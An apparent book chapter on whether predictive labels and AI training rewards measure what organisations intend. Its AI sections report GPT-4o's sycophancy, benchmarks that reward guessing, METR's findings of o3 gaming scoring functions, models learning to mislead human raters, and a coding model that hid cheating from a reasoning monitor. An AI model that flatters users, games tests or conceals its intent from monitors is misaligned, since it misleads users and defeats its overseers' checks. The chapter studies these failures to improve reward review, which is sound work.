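Dropping race from the inputs doesn't help much either if other inputs are related to it. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and one neighbourhood is 90% group A while the other is 90% group B. A model that uses only the neighbourhood will predict 36.2% for the first and 28.2% for the second, so 8 points of the 10-point gap remain. If nothing in the files was related to group, which is rare in medicine and credit, the model would predict 32.2% for everyone. The gap would disappear, but the prediction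 would still be too low.

Error rates can also depend on what the organisation does. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed the health-cost data, using high cost as a yes-or-no sign of medical need. Across all patients, high cost wrongly flagged 37% of those without the need and missed 38% of those with it. Among patients enrolled in the care programme, the figures were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that enrolled patients got closer supervision, which raised their bills. The hospital also tended to enrol people with high predicted costs, so some of the difference may have existed before the programme began. Either way, a reviewer shouldn't estimate error rates from enrolled patients and apply them to everyone else.

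### Comparing several labels

If the organisation already records several outcomes, the easiest test is to train the same kind of model on each one and compare which people the models select, as the hospital study did with cost and chronic conditions. Even if two models select nearly the same people, both of their targets could be poor proxies.

The reviewer can also test each model on the labels it wasn't trained to predict, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. A child welfare agency, for example, may record confirmed allegations of abuse, new referrals, foster care placements and hospital stays. If a model trained on confirmed allegations also predicts the other three, it seems to capture a real risk to children. Predicting hospital stays for injuries would be more convincing than predicting foster care placements. Caseworkers confirm allegations and have a large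 say in placements, so their mistakes can affect both labels, while other people record hospital stays.

A reviewer shouldn't choose a label simply because it is the easiest to predict. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who was predicting complications of diabetes. The data scientist started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney disease. But some of the model's inputs were kidney measurements closely related to the new label's definition, so it wasn't clear that the model had learned to predict anything. The project was meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

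A better way to choose between targets is to study the cases on which their models disagree. Suppose two models trained on different targets each select 300 of 10,000 patients, and 200 patients are on both lists, so each model selects 100 patients that the other doesn't. Doctors could read 50 files from each of these two groups, without knowing which model chose which patient, and judge who needs the programme. If they judge that 30 of the first 50 and 12 of the second 50 need it, the first target is better for this decision. The difference is 36 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 18 to 54, from only 100 files. This method can't find patients whom both models miss, so the doctors should also read some files from people on neither list.

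### Checking an outcome the model never saw

The health-cost study checked its model against an outcome the model was not trained to predict, and the playbook makes this a general procedure. The reviewer divides people into bands by score, such as tenths. For each band, she plots each group's average on the held-out outcome, with error bars. If one group's line is higher, people in that group are worse off, on average, than others with the same score. She then tests whether the groups differ at the cutoff score for getting help.

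A reviewer can draw the same graph for the training label. If the groups match on the label but not on the held-out outcome, the problem is probably the label. In the example above, patients with a predicted rate of 30% have a recorded rate of 30% in both groups, but their true rates are 32% and 44%. If the groups differ on the label as well, the model is also making a prediction error. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, make this kind of error. They estimate the right quantity, but less accurately for Black patients, probably because their makers developed them mainly on White patients.

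Organisations that don't record race can't draw these graphs directly. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest estimating race from surnames and addresses, a method that works better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals. A company that deletes race data to make its model fair may therefore make bias harder to detect.

The reviewer should also choose a comparison that suits the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department that used the triage index in the table above. An unnecessary first assessment is quick and does far less harm than a long wait for someone who is dangerously ill. Doctors and experienced nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the records. The index caught these conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. In a care programme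 with few places, a needless enrolment takes a place from somebody else, so it is better to compare the groups' average need at the same score.

The held-out outcome is also a proxy, so a reviewer should repeat the test with several outcomes that have different flaws. If diagnoses, blood tests and later emergencies all show the same gap, separate errors in each of them are unlikely to have produced it.

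### Collecting a few better labels

Sometimes no existing record is a good enough target. One of the interviewed data scientists was building a model to find people at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results accurately. The data scientist then noticed that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, while the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The team couldn't find a workable solution and dropped the project. Accuracy scores couldn't have revealed the problem because the data left out people who hadn't been tested.

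One of Obermeyer and colleagues' partners had a similar problem with diabetes. A common approach is to treat people without a blood sugar result as if their result were normal. This partner instead trained its model only on people who had been tested, then used it to score everyone. It planned to send home testing kits to the highest-scoring people who had never been tested. Early results suggested that these people disproportionately belonged to racial minorities and lived in poorer neighbourhoods. The kits will show how many of them have high blood sugar, but not how many people with low scores do. To find that out, the partner would have to send some kits at random.

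A random sample can be small. Suppose the hospital in the two-group example thoroughly examines 400 people from each group, whatever their records say. It should find about 160 ill people in each. If the records had missed 16 of those in group A and 56 in group B, the estimated miss rates would be 10%, give or take 5 points, and 35%, give or take 7. These estimates are precise enough to show that the label is much worse for group B. The sample is far too small to train most models, but the hospital could use the estimates to correct the recorded rates or to decide whether a larger collection is worth the money.

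In the interviews, Guerdan and colleagues found people using a small set of good labels to check a more easily obtained proxy. A developer of an online mathematics course wanted to know whether clearer wording helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The developer predicted reading ability from how students handled an early lesson, checked the predictions against the available scores, and then used the predictions for all students. This is reasonable for judging the wording of a lesson, but would be riskier for deciding which students get extra teaching, because the schools that shared their scores may not resemble the rest.

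Experts can also help improve a label's definition. Another interviewee was identifying diseases in animals from clinic records, which had no standard disease codes like those for people. The interviewee wrote a rule for each disease, had a vet read the notes of animals it seemed to classify wrongly, and revised it. This took 20 to 30 rounds, and the interviewee accepted that about 10% of cases would still be wrong. A reviewer should ask whether those errors are random or fall mostly on one group, such as animals whose owners can't afford tests.

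A quicker check is to compare the recorded rate of a disease with its known prevalence. A large mismatch suggests a poor proxy, but a match proves little because missed cases and false positives can cancel out. For example, if 40% of people have the disease, and the records miss 30% of them and wrongly include 20% of everyone else, the recorded rate is still 40%, even though 24% of the labels are wrong.

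### Combining labels

When every label has a different flaw, developers may combine them into one. The simplest combination is a weighted average. If $C$ is a patient's cost and $H$ a measure of illness, both on a scale from 0 to 100, the label might be

$$L = wC + (1-w)H.$$

Suppose one patient scores 80 for cost and 50 for illness, and another scores 50 for cost and 70 for illness. The first ranks higher if the weight on cost, $w$, is above 0.4, and the second if it is below. Equal weights therefore put the less ill patient first, even though they may look neutral. The reviewer should vary the weights and see who moves in or out of the selected group. She should also check the units. If developers add dollars to a count of conditions, the label will be almost entirely cost, because costs vary by thousands and the count varies by one or two.

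Developers can also combine measures to isolate something that none of them measures alone. One interviewee, who wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new university students, predicted school grades from standardised test scores and treated lower grades than expected as a sign of poor work ethic. Students with this label were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched who stayed and graduated, which is some evidence of predictive validity. But a student who works 30 hours a week or cares for a sick parent may also get lower grades than their test scores suggest and be more likely to drop out. The label would have failed a check of discriminant validity unless the developer could separate poor work ethic from lack of time.

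Latent class analysis is a statistical method that estimates the truth from several imperfect labels. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, and the frequencies of those combinations provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true rate and two error rates for each label. If the labels' errors are independent among people with the same true condition, the analyst can usually solve for all seven without a perfect label.

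Medical records often violate that assumption. A bill, a diagnosis and a prescription all require a visit, so someone who stays at home is negative on all three, and the method will treat him as almost certainly healthy. Hui and Walter's 1980 method needs only two labels and two populations with different true rates. However, it assumes that each label has the same error rates in both populations, so a reviewer who uses two racial groups as the populations can't test whether a label is worse for one of them.

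People within companies also resist complicated labels. One interviewee estimated how engaged students were with a latent variable model, which infers a hidden quantity from several measures. Engineers and product managers didn't trust the model when it showed that their new features hadn't worked. The interviewee went back to a single outcome that colleagues saw as "hard data", while accepting that the combined measure had been more valid.

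### What the recorded label can't reveal

All these methods add information or assumptions, because a label's error rates can't be estimated from the label alone. For example, the records show a rate of 27.2% for group B. This could happen if 40% of the group were ill and doctors missed 35% of them, or if 28.6% were ill and doctors missed only 10%, as in group A. The groups are equally ill in the first case, while group B is healthier in the second, and collecting more of the same records wouldn't help a reviewer tell which is true.

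Guerdan and colleagues show that two suitable facts from outside the records are enough to find both error rates. They call these anchors. One possible anchor is a set of people who certainly don't have the condition. If 2% of them have it on record, then $a$ is 2%. Another is a set of people who certainly have it, because the share of them without a recorded diagnosis is $b$. The third is the true rate for the whole group, perhaps from a health survey that tests a random sample. For group B, a survey finding of 40% and an $a$ of 2% give

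$$1 - a - b = \frac{0.272 - 0.02}{0.40} = 0.63, \quad \text{so} \quad b = 35\%.$$

A wrong anchor gives a wrong answer, and a reviewer can't detect the mistake from the records. Analysts sometimes assume that the person with the highest risk is certain to have the condition. Guerdan and colleagues tested this assumption on data from an Oregon lottery for public health insurance, where they had the original outcomes and added errors themselves. The highest estimated risk of a chronic condition was about 85%, so the assumption was false, and corrections that relied on it did badly. If the highest true risk in group B were also 85%, a reviewer who made this assumption would estimate $b$ at 44% instead of 35% and the corrected rate of illness at 47% instead of 40%.

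Even with sound anchors, correcting a label is not always better than leaving it alone. Guerdan and colleagues simulated five combinations of error rates. With known error rates, the corrected model classified the true outcome correctly 73% to 75% of the time. With estimated rates, it was right only 65% to 69% of the time, although the simulated data satisfied the assumptions exactly. A model that allowed for treatment but not for label error was right 51% to 75% of the time. It did best when both error rates were 20%, because equal error rates leave a 50% probability unchanged, and so the best yes-or-no classification stays the same. Correction is therefore most useful when errors go mainly in one direction, as missed diagnoses do.

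A reviewer who has no trustworthy anchors can calculate how inaccurate the label would have to be to change the conclusion. Guerdan and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis. In the example, group B is at least as ill as group A if doctors miss at least 35% of group B's cases, assuming the other error rates are right. The reviewer can then ask doctors whether a miss rate that high is plausible. Even if they are unsure, the hospital will know that its decision depends on the miss rate.

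### Who should choose the construct?

A hospital with perfect records of each patient's need, likely benefit and likely savings would still have to decide which of the three should determine who gets a place, and it couldn't use a validity test to make that choice. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many apparent disputes about measurement are disagreements about values. They object to settling such disagreements inside a formula, where the people affected can't easily take part.

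Developers often choose the label by default because they write the code that defines it. They should explain which labels are possible and what each one leaves out, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide who deserves a scarce place. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend that a senior executive take responsibility for the organisation's algorithms and work with a varied group of people from inside and outside it. One health plan they worked with used a committee of doctors, employers, policymakers and patients.

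This arrangement is sensible, but an executive who also answers for the budget has a reason to prefer a label that saves money, and an advisory committee can't block that choice. The organisation should therefore publish its chosen construct and its reasons, so that patients or borrowers can object before the model is in use. Where a law defines the target, as European law does for default in capital models, objections should go to the regulator.

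A reviewer should leave the choice of purpose to the organisation, but she can insist that a named person makes it and describes it without naming the label, as in a bank's statement of purpose. She can then test the label against that purpose, and patients who object to the choice will at least know what it was.

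## Where has the reward for a general-purpose AI been the wrong target?

A hospital's cost model has one label, but developers usually reward a chatbot for several things at once, and they have to choose each reward and how much it counts. They first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the rewards rate the model's responses to prompts, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

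### How developers make rewards

Many rewards start with people comparing answers. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict such choices. The usual method gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the reward model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer A. Developers can use the model to score millions of answers that nobody has read. The construct is the quality of the answer, including whether it is true, but the label records only which answer a rater preferred. If raters don't look up sources, an answer that cites an invented source can score as high as one that cites a real source.

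Users supply ratings too, by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are meant to measure whether the answer helped. They come from people with real questions and cost little to collect, but a user may press the button long before finding out whether the advice works. Users who press neither button leave no label, just as a lender has no repayment label for the applicants it refused.

For code and mathematics, developers can use software to run the model's code and check the results, or to compare its final answer with a known solution. The construct is a program that does its job or, in mathematics, sound reasoning. This kind of reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include, and a faulty argument can still end in the right number.

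### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Late that Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

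OpenAI already rewarded answers for being correct, helpful and safe, for following its published rules for its models, and for being liked by users. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

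OpenAI doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08 points. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would approve them all, because the honest answer would still score higher in each test. It would lead by 0.04 points even with any two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer would lead by 0.04.

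Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve launches specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to the new and old versions, and the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' positive response, and later called that decision wrong.

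The A/B test was very unlikely to find this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data as the new reward. A model trained to earn more approval should do well in such a test even if its advice is bad, just as a credit model can pass a back-test against a badly chosen definition of default. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging the conversations by something other than users' ratings.

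A review of the reward before training could have identified the risk. In the Oracle Test, the reviewer would imagine a model that gets a thumbs-up from everyone. Such a model might tell a man who is about to put his savings into a hopeless business that the plan is brilliant. OpenAI staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI says the new signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A review also couldn't have shown how strongly the signal would affect the model, because that depended on the signal's weight and on the other changes. To measure the effect, the company needed to test the trained model for sycophancy, and a review would have given it a reason to build that test.

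OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before release. It made these promises within days of the withdrawal, and its account of the causes was an early assessment that outsiders couldn't check.

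OpenAI's plan for the reward itself is less convincing. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A longer window would have helped the British lender that paid its examiners for avoiding early defaults, because the lender wanted long-run profit. But a ChatGPT user may stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that always agrees with him, so OpenAI would still need to compare satisfaction with a separate measure, such as experts' ratings of the advice.

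### Marking that rewards guessing

Language models often hallucinate, which means they state plausible falsehoods with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give two reasons, the first of which is pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

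Post-training ought to teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know".

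A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If each wrong answer costs $L$ points, guessing beats abstaining only when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of three raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of nine raises it to 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of two for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives three.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of four to test assistants that answer questions from a store of documents, so they should answer only when at least 80% sure.

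OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the formula to its figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −51 | −4 |

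The older model, o4-mini, scores higher on accuracy although it makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting just a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking. If each error lost a full point, both models would score below zero, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would outscore them.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth used a ten-point scale, but its instructions might still have put "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Some developers already use a better measure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, that Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a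 "net score" that subtracts a point for each error.

A benchmark score is not a training reward, and OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument is that developers use the scores to choose between models, data and training methods, and so end up favouring models that guess. That argument places much of the responsibility on public leaderboards, but developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise errors without waiting for the leaderboards to change.

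### What happens when right-or-wrong marking is the reward?

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) provide more direct evidence in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on competition mathematics, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for anything else. They tested the models on 246 problems that had no answer, for example because a necessary fact was missing. After training, no model declined to answer more than 2% of these problems. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, the training cut some models' refusal rates by more than 80%.

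Next, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Three of the models then declined 73%, 75% and 90% of the unanswerable test problems, but the smallest model still declined only 1%. The training also carried over to factual questions with no known answer, where those three models' refusal rates rose from under 10% to between 70% and 99%.

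Shi and colleagues call the loss in accuracy minimal, which is fair for most of their tests, but the four models lost between 3 and 10 percentage points on a set of 40 competition problems. The new labels were also imperfect. Another language model had written the unanswerable problems, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample to be sound. If some of the unsound problems could still be solved, the reward trained the models not to answer problems they should have answered.

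It is harder to show that rewards explain the hallucinations of models already in use. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested twelve open models from different stages of training on 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. For a third of the questions, no correct citation existed. The share of invented citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were, with no information about whether they were real. It scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. A rater who counted sources without checking them would probably favor the same output.

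But Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase invention most where it was most tempting, and the data did not show this. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models are better at following instructions, so they may supply citations just because someone asked for them. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", since proof would require changing the reward during training. Shi and colleagues did change the reward, but only for small models and mathematics problems.

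### Would penalties for errors be enough?

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model how a test will penalise errors. They tried this on SimpleQA with four models, using a simple method for reducing hallucinations in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the method lowered every model's accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to raise accuracy would have rejected the method. When they told the models that errors carried a one-point penalty, the method raised every model's score, and Gemini's went from 0.46 to 0.55.

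The announcement may matter less than the penalty. When the researchers applied the same penalty without announcing it, the method also improved all four scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.43 to 0.52. They report that the method also helps when the instructions announce no penalty, but for that comparison they changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude.

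Penalties also help only if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers to trust. This model should answer every question if the penalty is one point and none if it is three, which would prevent errors but make the model useless.

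Developers can also try to reward truth directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a reward designed to penalize any response that contains a false statement, while sparing correct answers and admissions of ignorance. The paper calls this reward a proxy for factual correctness. It defines a correct response as one in which evidence supports every claim, but the automatic checker looks for contradictions between the response and the documents it retrieves. A false claim that none of the documents mention could therefore pass. Before anyone trained a model, a reviewer could spot this gap by comparing the definition with the check.

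Right-or-wrong marking also has a fault that simple algebra can reveal. "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess might be right. Researchers still had to train models to learn how much this matters and whether fixing it reduces accuracy.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

When automatic tests supply the reward, a model can earn it with code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the developers wanted. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often OpenAI's o3 model did this on two of METR's own collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST.

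| | Runs | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 128 | 39 | 30% |
| HCAST | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |

All 47 cases came from five tasks, according to METR's breakdown. On one of them, which asked the model to make a program run faster, o3 gamed the score in all 21 runs. METR says reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, though its counts give a ratio of about 41. METR suggests o3 may have gamed RE-Bench more often because it could see the whole scoring function there. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different supporting software. METR noticed similar behaviour in other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

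A participant in a safety course later repeated part of this work in a week. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that o3 gamed the score in all 10 runs of one task. Clearer instructions made no difference, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to 3 out of 10. The samples are small and another language model judged the runs, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. The results also suggest that misunderstanding the task was not the only cause of the model's behaviour.

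These figures show how a finished model behaves when it can game a test, but not which training reward led to that behavior. The same limit applies to METR's August 2026 report on an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, which found that agents seemed mainly driven by understanding how the scorer worked. The scorer produced a test score, and nobody has shown that this score was also a training reward.

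Researchers have also studied what happens when the exploitable score is the training reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking during training coincided, under some conditions, with deception and sabotage. Naboulsi describes a 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because the model could game them. In 27% of training episodes, the researchers' monitoring flagged reasoning about how to please the grader. The model then misbehaved in situations unlike those tasks. Because the researchers selected the tasks this way, their results don't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

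A little algebra shows when a faulty test gives the most encouragement to game it. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that a model can pass without doing them, and $s$ the share it can do properly. If the two are unrelated, a model that takes every shortcut passes $q + (1-q)s$ of the tasks, while one that always does the work passes $s$. The difference is

$$q + (1-q)s - s = q(1-s).$$

If 16% of tasks have shortcuts, a model that can do 90% of the tasks properly gains only 1.6 percentage points by taking them, but a model that can do 20% gains 12.8 points. The incentive to take shortcuts is therefore greatest on hard tasks. Naboulsi reports that Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in science and mathematics problems. Models reached the right answer by an invalid shortcut 2.2% of the time on easy problems and 37.4% of the time on the hardest.

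Naboulsi also describes a 2026 audit in which Zhong and colleagues examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, found that a model could game 16% of them, and repaired the checking programs. Another team attacked ten benchmarks and found 219 flaws. Developers could audit the tests they use as rewards in the same way before they train on them. The reviewer has to try to pass each test without doing the task, because a test can look sensible and still accept a program that does nothing useful.

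Even a determined reviewer has limited time, while a model in training may attempt each task many times and is rewarded whenever a shortcut works. Developers therefore also have to watch what the model does. Some organisations that rank finished models now check passing attempts that look suspicious. Since August 2026, for example, the company Artificial Analysis has scored attempts on one coding benchmark as zero when it finds reward hacking.

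Monitoring can miss problems. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the trained model scored no worse than the original on many of the standard alignment tests. A detector that Ren and colleagues built specifically to find invalid shortcuts missed 39% of those that experts had confirmed.

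## Which lessons from reviewing targets carry over to reward design?

Developers can review a reward much as a bank validator reviews a target. Practices that depend on written reasons, or on a reviewer's power to reject the choice, need little change. Testing on past cases is less reliable for rewards, because training changes the model's behaviour to increase the reward, so its old answers are a poor guide to its new ones.

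### A written purpose and a record of alternatives

Suppose a company uses a reward model to train an assistant that answers health questions. Its statement of purpose should describe what it wants for users, such as getting accurate advice and learning when to see a doctor. A reviewer can then ask how well raters can judge these. If the stated purpose were only "answers that raters prefer", the reward would meet it by definition, just as a credit model's label would if the model's stated purpose were to predict that label.

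AI companies already do part of this. OpenAI, for example, rewards answers for following its published rules. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tied a list of written principles more closely to the reward. A language model used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its judgements of which was less harmful helped train the reward model. Documents like these cover a model's behaviour as a whole, but a reviewer would also want to know which part of the purpose each reward measures, because a rule that no reward measures may have little effect on training.

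Recording rejected alternatives takes little work, since developers only have to write down what they considered and why they dropped it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, includes a useful record of this kind. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek rewarded answers that passed automatic checks. It decided against using a reward model for these tasks because the model in training might learn to exploit it, and because retraining the reward model would take more computing power. The paper also describes unsuccessful attempts to reward individual steps of reasoning. A later team can check whether DeepSeek's reasons for rejecting these alternatives still hold, which it couldn't do if the paper described only the chosen reward.

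### Comparing several rewards

A validator can train a credit model on several labels in an afternoon and see which applicants' rankings change. To compare rewards the same way, a developer would have to train a copy of the language model on each one, which may be too expensive for the largest models. At lower cost, the developer could instead generate 50 answers to each question, find the one each candidate reward scores highest, and ask doctors to read the cases where the top-scoring answers differ.

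Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* why comparing reward models on ordinary test data isn't enough. They trained reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they could disagree sharply about the answers of a language model that had trained against one of them. Averaging several reward models' scores, or taking the lowest, reduced the language model's exploitation of their errors but did not end it, because the reward models shared some errors. Agreement between reward models trained on the same raters' choices is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as is agreement between two crime-prediction tools that both rely on arrests.

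### A check kept out of training

The comparison with patients' actual health exposed the flaw in the hospital cost model, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on rewards in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading and programming questions for which the researchers knew the correct answers. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, so a back-test against approval would have shown an improvement. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming ones.

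This practice carries over well, but the check is harder to keep independent. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to read a coding model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The monitor worked well until they made its verdict part of the reward. With enough training, the coding model still cheated but stopped revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

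Blood tests don't have this weakness, since patients' blood sugar doesn't adapt to a model that predicts their bills. A developer who wants a lasting check on a reward has to keep the check out of the reward. They should also avoid using it to choose between dozens of training runs, because picking the run that does best on a check is a mild form of training on it.

### Results by group

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same risk score. A reviewer of a reward could similarly check whether answers with the same reward are equally good for different users. Suppose that, among the assistant's answers with rewards between 2 and 3, doctors find 90% accurate when the question was in English but only 70% when it was in Hindi. The same reward would then mean worse advice in Hindi, perhaps because the company's Hindi-speaking raters had less medical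 knowledge.

Reviewers should also look at how preferences differ between groups of raters. If 70% of raters prefer a brief answer and 30% prefer a detailed one, a reward model trained on their pooled preferences will score the brief answer higher. An AI trained to strongly favour the higher score will then give brief answers nearly every time, not 70% of the time. The minority's preference narrows the gap between the two scores but may have almost no effect on the answers users get.

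In a related test, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) compared a chatbot's answers to users whose names suggested different genders and races, and reported that reinforcement learning had reduced harmful stereotypes. This is evidence about the effects of training, but the test wouldn't reveal a reward that measured quality less accurately for one group. Detecting that would require an outside judgement of quality for each group.

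### Control over changes

A European bank needs approval before it changes its definition of default. AI developers change rewards more casually, by rewording the instructions to raters, adding a test or adjusting a weight. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, which shows why developers should log these changes and test them together. Ten changes can form 1,024 combinations, far too many to train, but a developer can test the full package and then the package with each change removed in turn. That takes 11 training runs, or fewer if some changes are clearly harmless.

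An unchanged reward can also become unreliable when the model changes. A flaw in a programming test may be harmless while the model is too weak to find it. The developer should therefore review old rewards again before using them to train a more capable model, just as a bank should review its default definition when it starts offering payment holidays.

### A reviewer who can refuse

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour. This is a real power to refuse, but the company would use it after paying for the training and when customers may be waiting, so refusing before training would cost much less.

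In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It used the pause to strengthen its safeguards, including limits on network access and permissions. The decision was about containing the model, so it doesn't show a reviewer rejecting a reward for measuring the wrong thing.

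The company's general risk process may not cover such cases either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks under a California law and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act. A reward that trains a chatbot to flatter people could do a lot of harm without clearly belonging to either category. The person reviewing rewards therefore needs authority to act on ordinary failures as well as catastrophic ones.

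### Choosing the best of 100 answers

All these practices have to cope with an effect that is fairly mild in risk models and can be severe in training. Let $V$ be the true value of an answer and $E$ the error in its reward, so that the reward is

$$P = V + E.$$

Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of $P$ is then 2, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the highest reward among 100 answers averages

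$$1.41 \times 2.51 \approx 3.5.$$

Value and error contribute equally to the variation in $P$, so on average each accounts for half of any given reward:

$$E[V \mid P = p] = \frac{p}{2}.$$

The winning answer therefore has a true value of only about 1.8, and the other half of its score is luck. If the developer could have chosen by true value, the best of the 100 would have averaged 2.5.

The same effect occurs whenever hospitals select patients by an imperfect score. If need and error followed these distributions, the top 3% of patients would have an average score of 3.2 but an average true need of 1.6. The hospital would overestimate how ill these patients are, but they would still be much more ill than average. With normally distributed errors, stricter selection continues to raise the average true need of the patients chosen.

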